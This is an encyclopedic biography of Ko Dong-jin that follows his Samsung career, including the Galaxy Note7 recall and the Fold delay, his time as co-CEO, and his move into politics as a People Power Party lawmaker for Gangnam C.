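# Ko Dong-jin: from Samsung mobile engineer and co-CEO to National Assembly member

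## Education and career at Samsung from 1984 to 2015

Ko Dong-jin is a South Korean politician and former business executive who represents the Seoul constituency of Gangnam C in the National Assembly, the country's single-chamber parliament. Before entering politics, he spent 38 years at Samsung Electronics, where he took charge of the mobile phone business in December 2015 and later became one of the company's chief executives. English-language publications write his Korean name, 고동진, as Ko, Koh or Go Dong-jin. Samsung mostly used Dong Jin Koh or Dongjin Koh, and the technology press often shortened it to DJ Koh.

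Moving from business to parliament is not rare in South Korea. The Asia Business Daily, a Seoul newspaper, reported in January 2024 that Ko's party and its main rival had each introduced a former executive as a recruit on the same day, and that former executives of the internet company Naver and of Kakao Bank had entered politics before the previous election. Ko's route to the top of Samsung was less common. He joined as an ordinary employee and worked in personnel for more than ten years before moving into phones.

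### The company, the parliament and the parties

In the 2010s Samsung Electronics had three divisions. Device Solutions made chips and display panels, Consumer Electronics made televisions and household appliances, and IT & Mobile Communications (IM) made phones and the network equipment that telephone companies use. According to Samsung Electronics' *Corporate Governance Report 2018* (2018), each division head was also a chief executive with a seat on the board, which is why Samsung had several chief executives at once. The phone business was part of the IM division, so one person could run it while another headed the division, as was the case when Ko took charge of phones.

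The IM division, which made Samsung's phones, brought in the most revenue in 2015. Its 103.6 trillion won was more than twice the revenue of either the semiconductor business (47.6 trillion) or Consumer Electronics (46.9 trillion), according to Samsung Electronics' *2018 Annual General Meeting of Shareholders Reference Material* (2018). The semiconductor business already earned more operating profit, at 12.8 trillion won against 10.1 trillion for IM. Most of the phones were sold under the Galaxy brand, which Samsung also used for tablets and related devices.

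The National Assembly has 300 members, who serve four-year terms. In the April 2024 election, 254 constituencies each elected the candidate with the most votes, and a second vote for a party list filled the other 46 seats. Members do much of their work in standing committees, which are permanent and each examine bills and question ministries in one policy area. The floor leader of each larger party proposes members for these committees, the Speaker appoints them, and the seats are filled again halfway through the term. These assignments can cause heated disputes. In July 2026, the lawmaker Kwon Young-jin grabbed his own floor leader by the collar in a dispute over committee seats, and his party urged him to leave the party, according to 서울신문's *‘멱살’ 권영진에 자진 탈당 권유…국힘 “불응 땐 최고 수준 징계* (2026).

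Kwon and Ko both belong to the People Power Party (PPP), the main conservative party. It held the presidency under Yoon Suk Yeol when Ko joined in January 2024, but the liberal Democratic Party had a majority in the Assembly and kept it at the April election. The Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office in April 2025 for declaring martial law the previous December, and the Democratic Party's Lee Jae-myung won the presidential election that June. Ko therefore sat with the governing party for about a year and has been in opposition since, without ever being in the Assembly majority. 김 (2026) reported in *국힘 "李 이어 김민석도 의료권 침해"…'송곳 국감' 예고* that in October 2026 PPP members on the health committee were preparing to use the yearly audit of government to press the Lee administration over emergency care.

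### Industrial engineering, personnel and a master's degree

Ko was born in Seoul on 26 March 1961. He attended Kyungseong High School and then earned a bachelor's degree in industrial engineering at Sungkyunkwan University, both in Seoul. Industrial engineering deals with how to organise people, machines and materials so that a factory or office runs well. It is among the engineering subjects closest to management, and it does not in itself train students to design circuits or phones.

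Ko joined Samsung Electronics in 1984. The Asia Business Daily described his family background as poor. According to the publisher's description of his 2023 book of career advice, which appears in translation in Librairie Coréenne's *What is work*, he began at a research institute among colleagues with doctorates, foreign degrees and diplomas from the three most prestigious Korean universities, none of which he had attended. In this account, a superior told him that he had fallen short of expectations because his language skills were weak. He cancelled his weekday engagements to study English and became an assistant manager after three and a half years, about six months ahead of his peers. The description is promotional and follows the usual shape of a self-help story, so its details are best read as Ko's own version of events.

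Samsung has published little about this period. According to the company's fullest biography of Ko, in its 2018 shareholder material, Ko worked in Human Resources for over a decade before moving to the mobile business, but the biography gives no dates or job titles. Samsung Newsroom's *New President of Samsung Mobile Dongjin Koh Addresses His Vision and Philosophy* (2016) describes a decade in the same field and mentions that Ko learned about employee engagement there. Personnel work is compatible with a job at the research institute, since a research institute also has to hire, train and promote people, but neither biography establishes whether Ko's first job was technical.

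The master's degree is better documented. Samsung Electronics listed a Master of Science in Technology Policy from the University of Sussex, in England, with the year 1993, nine years after Ko joined the company. Newspaper profiles from 2024 give only his Sungkyunkwan degree. Technology policy is the study of how governments and companies fund, steer and regulate technical change, and students come to it from economics and politics as readily as from engineering.

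### Posts in the mobile business from 2002

Ko's career is much better documented from 2002 onward, because Samsung had to describe him to shareholders when he joined its board in 2018. The dates below come from the biography it prepared for them.

| Years | Post | Field |
|---|---|---|
| 2002–2006 | Head of the Samsung Electronics R&D Institute (UK) | Research, including software |
| 2006–2007 | Head of the Global Product Planning Group | Product planning |
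| 2007–2011 | Head of the Development Management Team | Management of phone development |
| 2011–2014 | Head of the Technology Strategy Team | Technology choices and alliances with other companies |
| 2014–2015 | Head of the Mobile R&D Office | Development of phones and their software |

In the British post, Ko ran a technical organisation for the first time. He had studied in Britain nine years earlier. Samsung Newsroom credited him with bringing important software innovations to the company from there, but did not name any. Korean newspapers refer to a European research centre, which is almost certainly the same organisation.

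In 2006 Ko moved to product planning, which at a phone maker means deciding which models to build, for which buyers and at what price, then persuading engineers and sales offices that the plan is sound. That year he also lost the hearing in his left ear, which Librairie Coréenne presents as the worst crisis of his life, and his wife advised him to retire. He stayed, and within about a year he was head of the Development Management Team, which he led for four years.

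Samsung has given conflicting accounts of what Ko did next. In the 2016 profile, it had him leading the Technology Strategy Team from 2007 to 2015. In 2018, both in the shareholder material and in a stock exchange notice, Samsung Electronics' *Appointment of New Representative Directors* (2018), it dated that post from 2011 to 2014 and put development management before it. The two 2018 documents appeared within weeks of each other and probably draw on one internal CV, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. The dates Samsung gave in 2018 are still the better ones because they form an unbroken sequence, whereas the 2016 profile has Ko leading the strategy team and heading the R&D office during the same months. Most likely, someone writing a short introduction to an interview merged two posts into one.

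Among these jobs, Samsung described the duties of only the strategy role. Ko's task was to form alliances with partner companies so that new technology could reach the market. The work involved negotiation as much as engineering, because a phone maker buys or licenses much of what goes into its products and needs outside firms to support the rest.

Ko's last and largest post before the promotion was head of the Mobile R&D Office, with the rank of executive vice president. He oversaw both software and hardware. In December 2015, the company named two new heads for the office to succeed him, Injong Rhee for software and Roh Tae-moon for hardware, according to Samsung Newsroom's *Samsung Electronics Announces Annual Reorganization for 2016* (2015).

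### Ko's part in the products

In 2018, when Samsung Electronics was asking shareholders to vote for Ko, it called him "instrumental" in winning a strong foothold in North America in the mid-2000s and in launching flagship phones, the Galaxy Gear line of wearable devices, the payment service Samsung Pay and the security system Knox. The company had reason to be generous, and "instrumental" could mean that he thought of a product, managed the people who built it, or found the partners it needed. Comparing the launches with the posts he held narrows this down somewhat.

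Knox protects the data on a phone and lets an employer keep work files on it separate from private ones. Samsung released Knox and the first Gear watch in 2013, when Ko was running technology strategy. He was formally responsible for alliances, not for writing the software or designing the watch. It seems reasonable to credit him with a part in how these products came together and the development teams with inventing them.

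Ko has a stronger claim to credit for Samsung Pay, which lets people pay in shops with their phones. It started in 2015, when he headed the office that developed Samsung's phones and their software. *Samsung shakes up leadership* (Jackson, 2015), a trade press report on his promotion, lists it among the projects he had recently overseen, together with Knox and Tizen, an open-source software platform. Ko had just spent several years arranging alliances, which may have been useful because a payment service depends on banks and card companies, but no account describes what he personally did on Samsung Pay.

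According to Display Daily's *Samsung Switches Mobile Chief*, Ko was in charge of developing the Galaxy S6 and the Note 5, both released in 2015. This fits the Note 5's timing, since it came out in August and Ko had taken over the R&D office in 2014. But the S6 reached shops in April, and a flagship phone takes a year or more to develop, so some of the main decisions about it may have come before he took over.

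The claim that Ko planned the Galaxy Note, the series of large-screen phones with a stylus that began in 2011, is plausible but not well documented. The Asia Business Daily called this planning Ko's greatest achievement, dated it to Ko's years in development management, and traced the nickname "Galaxy Legend" to it. The dates fit, and Ko had come to that job from product planning. But the article appeared on the day the PPP welcomed Ko as a recruit, when flattering summaries were circulating, and Samsung's own biography of Ko mentions only "flagship models", not the Note.

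The North American claim is the hardest to connect to a specific role. Ko ran a laboratory in Britain until 2006, then spent only about a year in global product planning. Samsung did not explain which role helped it sell phones in the United States, or how.

Ko's work was only one part of Galaxy's rise. Others headed the phone business throughout his time in development. J.K. Shin led it in the later years and presented the Note 5 on stage in New York. Samsung's chip and display businesses supplied many of the parts. Galaxy's rise had also stalled by the time Ko moved up. A Reuters report in Fortune, *Samsung’s Mobile Chief Will Step Back from Its Smartphone Business* (2015), described the smartphone business as struggling.

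### How far "engineer" fits

Samsung's 2018 shareholder material describes Ko's early work as Human Resources and technology policy, although profiles tend to suggest an engineer who rose through the ranks. That description fits his degree and, more loosely, the years from 2002, when he directed research and then development, but not the first half of his career. The two other executives whom Samsung was promoting to chief executive at the same time had both started in research. Kim Ki-nam, the head of the chip division, had begun with six years as an engineer in semiconductor research and held a doctorate in electrical engineering. Kim Hyun-suk, of Consumer Electronics, had joined as a senior researcher with a master's degree in the same subject.

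Ko's technical authority came from managing people who designed phones, and Samsung has not credited him with a design, patent or software of his own. His personnel work may have prepared him well for that role. His publisher emphasizes that, as head of mobile development, he regularly corresponded with employees of any rank over the company's internal network, and the book grew out of those exchanges. In December 2015 Samsung made him president of the whole phone business, while Shin remained above him as head of the IM division.

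## Head of Samsung's mobile phone business and co-CEO

When Ko took over Samsung's mobile business in December 2015, it was still the world's largest phone maker, but it was losing customers. NDTV reported that Apple was gaining in expensive phones, and Chinese companies such as Huawei and Xiaomi in cheap ones. Samsung's share of smartphone sales had slipped below a quarter, and its quarterly mobile profit was less than half its peak, according to Lee (2015) in *Samsung replaces mobile chief as smartphone lead dwindles*.

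### Titles and dates

Samsung's announcements contradict the claims in some online biographies that Ko became head of all of Samsung Electronics in 2015 and that he became co-CEO only in 2020.

| Date | What changed | Ko's posts afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 December 2015 | Samsung names Ko president of the phone business, under J.K. Shin | Head of the mobile business |
| 31 October 2017 | Ko succeeds Shin as head of the IM division | Head of the IM division and the mobile business |
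| 23 March 2018 | Ko joins the board and becomes a representative director | Co-CEO, still with both of the earlier posts |
| 20 January 2020 | Roh Tae-moon takes over the mobile business | Co-CEO and head of the IM division |
| 7 December 2021 | Samsung merges the IM and Consumer Electronics divisions under Han Jong-hee | No division; a board seat until early 2022 |

It is not obvious exactly when Ko became co-CEO. When Samsung (2017) announced the new division heads that October, it said that it would keep three co-CEOs and that the appointments took effect at once. But the outgoing heads stayed on the board until the following March, and Fox Business' *Samsung Electronics Shakes Up Top Leadership Lineup* noted that the company had not said whether their successors would be CEOs. The formal step came on 23 March 2018, when Samsung Electronics appointed Ko a representative director, who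 has the power to act for the company under Korean law. Samsung's *2022 Annual General Meeting of Shareholders Reference Material* (2022) lists him as president and CEO, with a board seat since 2018.

In January 2020, Ko stopped running the phone business but remained head of the division it belonged to, as Lee reported in *Samsung Electronics Announces 2020 Regular Executive Team Personnel Changes*.

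In December 2021 Samsung replaced all three of its division heads, including Ko. A company official described the move as "bold generational change based on performance", according to Kim in *Samsung Electronics Semiconductor, Home Appliance, and Mobile Command Heads All Replaced*. Kim Ki-nam of the chip division became chairman of Samsung's research institute, but Samsung (2021) announced no new post for Ko or for Kim Hyun-suk of Consumer Electronics. The change is hard to read as a judgment on Ko alone, though the chip chief clearly fared better. Ko's last day as CEO is uncertain. Han formally became CEO on 15 February 2022, and Ko was due to leave the board around the shareholders' meeting that March.

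### The Galaxy Note7

Samsung presented the Galaxy Note7 in New York on 2 August 2016 and released it in ten markets on 19 August, at $850 or more in the United States. Critics liked it, and orders exceeded supply. Five days after the release, a report of an exploding phone appeared in South Korea, according to Fortune's *Here's the Timeline of Samsung's Galaxy Note 7 Recall Crisis* (2016), and on 31 August Samsung held back shipments to South Korean carriers.

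On 2 September Ko announced that Samsung would stop sales and replace the 2.5 million phones already sold. The company had confirmed 35 fires or explosions and estimated that about one phone in 42,000 had a faulty battery, but it could not tell which ones. *Samsung recalls Galaxy Note 7 after battery explosions* (Lee, 2016) reports that Ko blamed a "tiny problem in the manufacturing process" at one of two battery suppliers, which he would not name, and said the cost made his heart ache. Samsung left phones sold in China out of the recall because they had the other supplier's battery.

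The US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) announced its own formal recall only on 15 September. By then Samsung had received 92 reports of batteries overheating in the US, including 26 reports of burns, according to the CPSC's *Samsung Recalls Galaxy Note7 Smartphones*.

The replacement phones used batteries from the second supplier. On 29 September Samsung said that more than a million people were using Note7s with safe batteries. In the first week of October, smoke from a replacement phone led to the evacuation of a Southwest Airlines plane. AT&T and T-Mobile stopped handing out replacements on 9 October, and two days later Samsung ended production permanently. Its shares fell 8 percent that day, cutting its market value by nearly $20 billion, as Toh (2016) reported in *Samsung Discontinues the Galaxy Note 7 Over Fire Concerns*. The Chinese exemption ended too, and Samsung recalled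 all 190,984 phones sold on the mainland. Worldwide, the recalls reached 3.1 million phones.

### Ko's decision to recall early

Ko appears to have pushed for the first recall. Engadget's *Samsung's hurried Galaxy Note 7 recall doomed the phone* relays a Wall Street Journal report, based on unnamed insiders, that he thought a quick recall was right even though the evidence was incomplete. Some colleagues questioned how serious the problem was, and a few suspected that the fires were fake. Lee Jae-yong, the heir to the Samsung group, sided with Ko. The evidence was scans showing a bulge in batteries from Samsung SDI, a sister company, and no comparable bulge in the other supplier's, according to Electronic Design's *Failure to engage regulators early may have doomed smartphone* (2016).

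Critics said Samsung should have found the cause first. The Wall Street Journal argued in the same report, which Android Authority quoted, that Samsung had temporarily bypassed the CPSC's formal process and so may have kept regulators from learning more about the cause.

Later findings weaken this criticism. *Samsung Recall Support Note7 Investigation Root Cause Analysis* (White, 2017) presents the work of Exponent, an engineering firm that examined the batteries independently. When Exponent first examined the second supplier's batteries, it found nothing wrong. The defect appeared only in batteries made after that examination was complete. More study of the existing stock in early September might therefore have cleared the second supplier as well.

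Ko's more serious mistake was probably the speed of the replacement programme. He promised new phones within about two weeks, so one supplier suddenly had to provide far more batteries. MPR News' *Samsung pins blame on batteries for Galaxy Note 7 fires* (2017) reported that the rush to replace the first phones partly caused the second fault. Samsung was right to take dangerous phones away from customers quickly, but it was already offering refunds and, in the United States, a Galaxy S7 with the price difference paid back. It could have relied on those alone while it tested the new batteries for longer.

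### The inquiry and its findings

On the day production ended, Ko wrote to employees that he could not help feeling frustrated as chief of the division, and promised to find the cause "at any cost", according to Business Standard. He presented the results in Seoul on 23 January 2017. About 700 researchers and engineers had tested more than 200,000 phones and 30,000 batteries. Exponent and two testing and certification companies, UL and TÜV Rheinland, had also run separate investigations.

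A lithium-ion battery has a positive and a negative electrode with a thin separator between them. If the electrodes touch, the battery short-circuits, heats up and may catch fire. In the first supplier's batteries, the pouch was too small for its contents and bent the negative electrode at one corner, which could damage the separator. In the second supplier's batteries, poor welding had left sharp ridges of metal on the positive side. As the battery swelled and shrank during charging, the ridges could push through to the negative electrode. Some of these batteries also lacked the protective tape that should have covered the weld. White reported no fault in the phone's own circuits that could have started the fires.

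Samsung SDI confirmed that it was one of the two suppliers, and AnandTech's *Samsung Reveals Root Cause of Galaxy Note7 Battery Fires* identified the maker of the replacement batteries as Amperex Technology. Ko ruled out suing either supplier. He said Samsung was to blame for not checking that the parts were safe, whoever had made them, according to *Samsung blames Galaxy Note 7 fires on faulty batteries* (2017). He also acknowledged that Samsung had set the target for the battery's specifications, according to Comms Business. An ambitious target leaves a supplier less room for error. Tom Kang, an analyst at Counterpoint Technology, thought Samsung had put design, thinness and battery capacity ahead of safety.

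The failure cut Samsung's operating profit by $5.3 billion, according to Jin and Lee (2017), in *Samsung says batteries caused Note 7 fires, may delay new phone launch*. That was far less than the $17 billion some analysts had feared in October. Samsung introduced an eight-point battery check that included X-rays and repeated charging, and appointed four outside advisers, including the chemist Clare Grey of Cambridge and the materials scientist Yi Cui of Stanford. Ko also delayed unveiling the next flagship, the Galaxy S8, to make sure it was safe.

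Ko called the episode the worst stretch of his 33 years with the company, but he did not resign and Samsung did not remove him. In 2024 he defended staying on, telling The Asia Business Daily that people in business take responsibility by staying to manage a problem, whereas political leaders are expected to step down.

### Recovery in 2017

The Note7 fires nearly wiped out the IM division's operating profit, which fell from 4.3 trillion won in the second quarter of 2016 to 0.1 trillion in the third. Profit recovered to 2.5 trillion won in the fourth quarter, largely because people kept buying the older Galaxy S7. The S8 went on sale in April 2017, and second-quarter profit reached 4.1 trillion won, close to its level before the fires. One analyst had predicted that the fires would end the Note7 name, but Samsung continued the wider Note series with the Note8 in September.

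The S8 and Note8 completed a recovery that an older phone had begun. Samsung credited Ko with "solid results in the mobile business" when it made him head of the IM division that October.

### Bixby and AI in devices

The Galaxy S8 also introduced Bixby, Samsung's voice assistant. Apple, Google and Amazon already had assistants that answered questions. Samsung wanted Bixby to let users do by voice whatever an app allowed by touch, and gave it a dedicated button on the side of the S8. Injong Rhee, one of the two executives who had succeeded Ko in mobile research and development, led the project.

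Bixby was unfinished when the S8 went on sale in April 2017. Its voice commands came to South Korea in May and to American users only in July. The phones also carried Google's assistant, so customers already had an alternative.

Ko presented AI at the time mainly as a way to control and connect devices. In August 2017 he told CNBC that Samsung was working on a smart speaker because he wanted people to have a good experience with the company's devices at home. Samsung showed the speaker, the Galaxy Home, a year later but never put the full-size version on general sale. In November 2018 the company opened Bixby to outside developers, since an assistant that operates apps is of little use unless the apps' makers support it.

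### The Galaxy Fold

Samsung unveiled the Galaxy Fold in February 2019. The phone opened like a book to a screen the size of a small tablet, cost $1,980, and was due in American shops on 26 April. In mid-April, several journalists who had received early units reported that the screens had failed within days. Some had peeled off a plastic layer that looked like a removable protector but was part of the display. Other screens broke with the layer still in place, in at least one case after debris got behind the panel.

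Samsung postponed the launch four days before the sale date. In July, Ko told The Independent, a British newspaper, that the affair was embarrassing and that he had pushed the phone through before it was ready. Samsung's engineers tucked the edges of the plastic layer under the frame, closed gaps around the hinge and strengthened the screen from behind. The phone went on sale in South Korea in September.

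The faults emerged before any customer had bought the phone, so this failure cost Samsung far less than the Note7. But Ko had admitted to the kind of haste that harmed the replacement programme in 2016. The checks Samsung added after the fires covered batteries and would not have stopped an executive from setting too early a date for a new kind of screen.

Royole, a display maker based in Shenzhen, presented a phone with a folding screen, the FlexPai, in October 2018 and began taking orders in China, almost four months before Samsung unveiled the Fold. The Asia Business Daily was therefore wrong to call the Fold the world's first foldable smartphone, as was Samsung's 2022 shareholder material to describe foldables as "a category that we created". The FlexPai was bulky, with clumsy software, and few people bought one. Samsung can fairly claim that it was the first large phone maker to sell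 a foldable and that it did the most to make foldables a regular product line.

Ko also shares the credit with his Samsung colleague Roh Tae-moon. Lokmat Times' *Samsung names Roh Tae-moon new smartphone business chief* (2020) described Roh as the key figure behind the foldable phone, and Lee's report on the 2020 appointments said he had "created the Galaxy legend". In 2024, however, The Asia Business Daily gave Ko the main credit for Galaxy's success.

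### Results from 2015 to 2021

The 2019–2021 figures below come from Samsung's 2022 shareholder material, and earlier figures come from its annual results. They cover the whole IM division, including network equipment. Ko ran only the phone business until October 2017, and Roh ran the phone business from January 2020.

| Year | IM revenue (trillion won) | IM operating profit (trillion won) | Profit as share of revenue |
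|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 103.6 | 10.1 | 9.8% |
| 2016 | 100.3 | 10.8 | 10.8% |
| 2017 | 106.7 | 11.8 | 11.1% |
| 2018 | 100.7 | 10.2 | 10.1% |
| 2019 | 107.3 | 9.3 | 8.6% |
| 2020 | 99.6 | 11.5 | 11.5% |
| 2021 | 109.3 | 13.6 | 12.5% |

Ko's record on profit was good overall, although the division's best years came after Roh had taken over the phones. The division earned about a third more in 2021 than in 2015, and its profit rose even in the year of the Note7. Its lowest profit of the period came in 2019, the last year Ko ran the phones himself. BusinessLIVE's *Samsung names new co-CEOs after merging two divisions* (2021) noted that Samsung was still the largest phone maker by volume when he left.

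However, Samsung's smartphone shipments fell from about 325 million in 2015, just under 23 percent of the world total, to 272 million in 2021, about 20 percent, according to the research firm IDC. Its remaining lead was partly luck, since Huawei briefly overtook it in 2020 before American sanctions cut Huawei off from the chips it needed. The IM division's share of Samsung's operating profit also fell, from about 38 percent in 2015 to 26 percent in 2021, mostly because profit from chips more than doubled.

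China was the clearest failure. Samsung's share of smartphone sales there fell from roughly a fifth in 2013 to single digits by the time Ko took over, and it kept falling under him. The Note7 probably hurt sales further, since Samsung first told Chinese buyers that their phones were safe and then recalled every one of them. When investors raised the matter at the March 2018 shareholders' meeting, Ko promised to restore Samsung's reputation in the country. He said he had replaced senior managers there and simplified the sales teams, according to CDRinfo. By the middle of that year Samsung's share was below 1 percent, and in 2019 the company closed its last phone factory in China.

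## Entry into politics, the 2024 election and parliamentary posts

After leaving Samsung's board in early 2022, Ko stayed with the company as an adviser. He published a book of career advice in 2023, joined the PPP in January 2024 and took his seat in the National Assembly on 30 May.

### The book, the lectures and the invitation

The book grew out of letters that Ko wrote to Samsung employees once or twice a month for a year as chief executive. He later turned them into advice for young people and new professionals, he told The Asia Business Daily in April 2026. Requests for lectures followed, and Ko, by then an adviser, had time to accept them. Weekend talks that he expected to last an hour and a half sometimes ran past two hours because the audience kept asking questions. Ko said he felt deeply for the people he met and wondered how long he could go on advising them personally. The PPP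 invited him at this point, and he said he accepted because he thought he could be more persuasive inside an institution than alone.

Han Dong-hoon, a former justice minister who had become the party's interim leader in December 2023, personally asked Ko to join, The Asia Business Daily reported two days before the party presented him. An official on the party's talent recruitment committee told the newspaper that the party wanted Ko to be able to work "in any capacity".

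The welcoming ceremony took place at the National Assembly on 22 January 2024. Han, who normally used an iPhone, took a selfie with Ko on a Galaxy, according to The Korea Times' *Rival parties recruit former Samsung, Hyundai executives ahead of elections* (2024). Han called Ko a symbol of 40 years of South Korean information technology and credited him with keeping Galaxy advertisements in New York's Times Square. The party hoped to use Ko's technological expertise to strengthen the economy, according to *Former Samsung, Hyundai presidents join opposing political parties* (채, 2024).

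Neither newspaper quoted Han on young people, the subject Ko later gave as his reason for joining. The two accounts could both be true, since Ko and the party may have had different reasons. But Ko gave his account more than two years later, after he had made young people his main theme, and it leaves out the Samsung record that made him attractive to the party.

The Democratic Party presented its own executive, Kong Young-woon, on the same day. Kong had been a newspaper journalist before he joined Hyundai Motor in 2005. He worked in public relations, became a president of the company in 2018 with responsibility for strategy and planning, and retired in 2022. Lee Jae-myung, then the party's leader, said it needed people with large economic achievements to make policy and laws. According to 채, the two parties were competing for business leaders because both expected growth and jobs to dominate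 the campaign.

### Gangnam C and the April 2024 election

In January the press expected Ko to stand in Suwon, a city south of Seoul where Samsung Electronics has its headquarters. The Asia Business Daily named Suwon Mu, one of the city's five constituencies, and mentioned a high place on the party list as the alternative. Ko said only that he had to discuss the matter with the party's leaders.

Running in Suwon would have been a serious risk. The Democratic Party won all five Suwon seats in 2020 and again in 2024. In March the PPP instead nominated Ko in Gangnam C, without a primary. This part of Gangnam, one of Seoul's richest districts, includes Daechi, famous for its private tutoring academies. The sitting PPP member, Yoo Gyeong-joon, wanted to run there again, but the party moved him to a constituency in Hwaseong, south of Seoul, where he lost.

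Ko's opponent was Park Kyung-mee of the Democratic Party, who was a spokesperson for the presidential office in 2021 and 2022. Ko won with 66,597 votes, or 66.28 percent.

Kong had a much harder contest in Hwaseong B against Lee Jun-seok, a former PPP leader who had founded his own party. Exit polls put Kong ahead by 43.7 percent to 40.5, but the lead changed hands during the night and Lee won with less than 43 percent. 다음뉴스's *Former biz leaders receive mixed results in election* (2024) also covered three other former executives who ran that day.

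| Candidate | Former company | Party | Constituency | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ko Dong-jin | Samsung Electronics | PPP | Gangnam C, Seoul | Won with 66.3% |
| Choi Eun-seok | CJ CheilJedang (food) | PPP | Dong-Gunwi A, Daegu | Won with nearly 75% |
| Kang Chul-ho | HD Hyundai Robotics | PPP | Yongin D, Gyeonggi | Lost; the winner had 51% |
| Kong Young-woon | Hyundai Motor | Democratic | Hwaseong B, Gyeonggi | Lost; the winner had under 43% |
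| Lee Jae-sung | NCSoft (games) | Democratic | Saha B, Busan | Lost; the winner had 56% |

The constituency seems to have mattered more than the candidate's business career. Ko and Choi ran in conservative strongholds. Kong and Kang ran in the contested suburbs south of Seoul, and Lee Jae-sung faced a PPP member who had won five elections.

Ko's own vote share also suggests that his fame had little effect on the result. Yoo, who had not run a famous company, won Gangnam C with about 65 percent in 2020. In June 2026 the PPP's candidate for mayor of the whole Gangnam district, a former speaker of Seoul's city council, won 65.89 percent, according to Herald Business. Ko may have brought in a few extra votes, but almost any PPP candidate would have won the seat. His fame probably helped him more with the party leaders who decided the nomination.

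### Four aims and the lectures to young people

Ko says he entered the Assembly with four aims:

- the future of young people
- stronger South Korean software
- stronger small and medium-sized companies
- active support for marginalised groups

The second and third are close to his earlier work at Samsung, but he has spoken most about the first. In the Asia Business Daily interview, he compared the work to pouring one bucket of clean water into the Han River, which runs through Seoul.

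By April 2026, Ko had by his own count lectured 45 times since entering the Assembly, about twice a month. He organised 18 of these lectures as mentoring sessions and was invited to give the other 27. He went mainly to universities, including Yonsei, Korea University and KAIST, a science and technology university. He also visited Meister schools, vocational high schools that train students for particular industries. Outside education, he met young people taking over family businesses and new employees in shipbuilding, chemicals, gaming and cosmetics.

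Ko runs a separate lecture series, the "Saturday Campus". Each session lasts about a month and combines mentoring with weekend lectures on advanced industries, history and leadership. He held one in the second half of 2025 and another in the first half of 2026, and planned a third for after the local elections that June. Anyone in the country may attend, not only his constituents, and the small fee covers the venue. Participants can send further questions through a website. Ko said he answered all of them and that some took him 40 minutes.

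His evidence that this helps is anecdotal. A sales employee at a chemical company wrote that a session had changed his life and improved his results at work. A nurse whose colleagues called her nosy for doing more than her share decided, after reading Ko's book, that this was the right way for her to live. Ko would call the lectures a success if even one listener in a hundred changed course. Nobody appears to have measured how many do, and people who write to a speaker are usually satisfied.

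Ko's lectures also don't fit his stated reason for going into politics. He said he joined the party because he could achieve more within an institution than by advising people himself. Yet when the newspaper asked what he had done for young people as a lawmaker, he described lectures, mentoring and written answers, much the same work as before. He could have given this advice without a seat in parliament, though the seat may bring him more invitations.

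Asked about policy, Ko admitted he had no clear-cut answer. The number of young people neither working nor looking for work, whom South Korean statistics classify as "resting", had passed 400,000. Ko recalled that people of his generation believed they could buy a three-bedroom flat somewhere in Seoul about 15 years after joining a company. He blamed high housing prices on policies that held back demand without adding supply, and called for more housing. He also proposed cheaper electricity or land for companies that moved to other regions and hired local people. Such measures could reach far more people than a lecture tour, but they depend on a government and an Assembly majority that his party does not control.

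In the longer term, Ko plans to open a "modern seowon" in Seoul. Seowon were private Confucian academies where scholars of the Joseon dynasty (1392–1910) taught after retiring from office. Ko wants to advise young visitors there on fixed days each week and bring in acquaintances to do the same. The academy would be a non-profit, and he is considering paying for some of the young people to study abroad. He described it as part of his "second life", so he may be planning it for after he leaves parliament.

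### Committee and party posts

Ko began his term in mid-2024 on the standing committee for trade, industry, energy, small businesses and start-ups. The committee examines bills on industrial policy, including support for chip makers, and oversees the ministry for small businesses, so it directly covers his third aim.

The mid-term renewal of committee seats in 2026 was unusually bitter. On 30 June the Democratic Party elected its 11 committee chairs without the PPP, which objected to its rival keeping both the Speaker's post and the powerful legislation and judiciary committee. The PPP boycotted the Assembly until 21 July. Two days later members elected six PPP chairs, including Kim Sung-won for the trade and industry committee, the online newspaper iNews24 reported. Ko, a first-term member, was not among them because, by PPP custom, third-term members settle the chairs among themselves.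 It is unclear whether he kept his ordinary seat on the trade and industry committee or moved to another committee.

Ko rose faster within the party. Han had resigned as interim leader after the April defeat, but members elected him leader that July. On 26 August 2024, less than three months after Ko had taken his seat, the party put Ko in charge of its talent recruitment committee, which had handled his own entry in January. The Asia Business Daily called him co-chair in its headline but head in the article. "Head" is probably right, since the article named no second chair.

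Ko's appointment was one of three meant to win over groups and regions where the PPP was weak. Jo Bae-sook took charge of relations with Honam, the south-western region that votes heavily for the Democratic Party, and Oh Shin-hwan took charge of the area around Seoul. Ko's committee had the third target, young people, which matched his own first aim. Oh said the party had lost three general elections in a row. Han said that, with no election close, it was time to strengthen the party's substance.

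Han, the leader who had chosen Ko, resigned less than four months later, after the Assembly impeached President Yoon. That left Ko little time to show results under him. Ko is not known to have held a more senior party post since.

### Martial law, impeachment and Han's break with the party

President Yoon declared martial law late on 3 December 2024. Early the next morning, 190 members of the Assembly voted unanimously to demand its end. Eighteen of the PPP's 108 members took part, but Ko did not. His absence does not establish that he supported martial law, because police had blocked the gates of the Assembly and the PPP's floor leader had called members to the party's headquarters instead. Han opposed the declaration from the start, and most of the 18 were considered his allies.

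On 7 December the first attempt to impeach Yoon failed because too few members voted. Impeaching a president takes 200 votes, and all but three PPP members stayed away. Ko again did not vote. His absence had a clearer effect this time, since the party was using the boycott to block the motion.

The second impeachment attempt succeeded a week later. All 300 members voted, with 204 in favour, so at least 12 PPP members broke with the party's official position. Seven had announced beforehand that they would. Ko was not one of them, and his vote is unknown because the ballot was secret. Han lost the support of much of the party because he had called for impeachment before this vote, and this led to his resignation.

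Han later left the PPP's ranks and won a parliamentary by-election in Busan as an independent in June 2026. On 20 August, the party's ethics committee suspended the membership rights of four lawmakers, including Jin Jong-oh, who received two years, partly for helping Han's campaign, according to 김 (2026), in *국힘, '현역 4인'에 중징계⋯조경태·권영진·진종오, 국힘으로 총선 출마 불가*. The penalty in effect bars Jin from standing for the PPP in April 2028. Jin had called the case an attempt to turn the party into private property, in a Facebook post that iNews24 reported.

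Han had invited Ko into politics and given him his first party post, so the break put Ko in an awkward position. He stayed in the PPP and was not among the four members it punished. That is weak evidence about his loyalties, because a member could sympathise with Han without campaigning for him.

### Role in December 2026

As of December 2026, Ko is a first-term opposition lawmaker for Gangnam C, and his term runs until May 2028. He still specialises in industry. On 16 July 2026 he hosted a forum at the Assembly to challenge the Lee government's plan for a chip-making cluster in Honam. *고동진 의원, 16일 '호남 반도체의 허구와 실상' 국회 토론회 개최* (신, 2026) announced the forum as a test of whether the plan was feasible.

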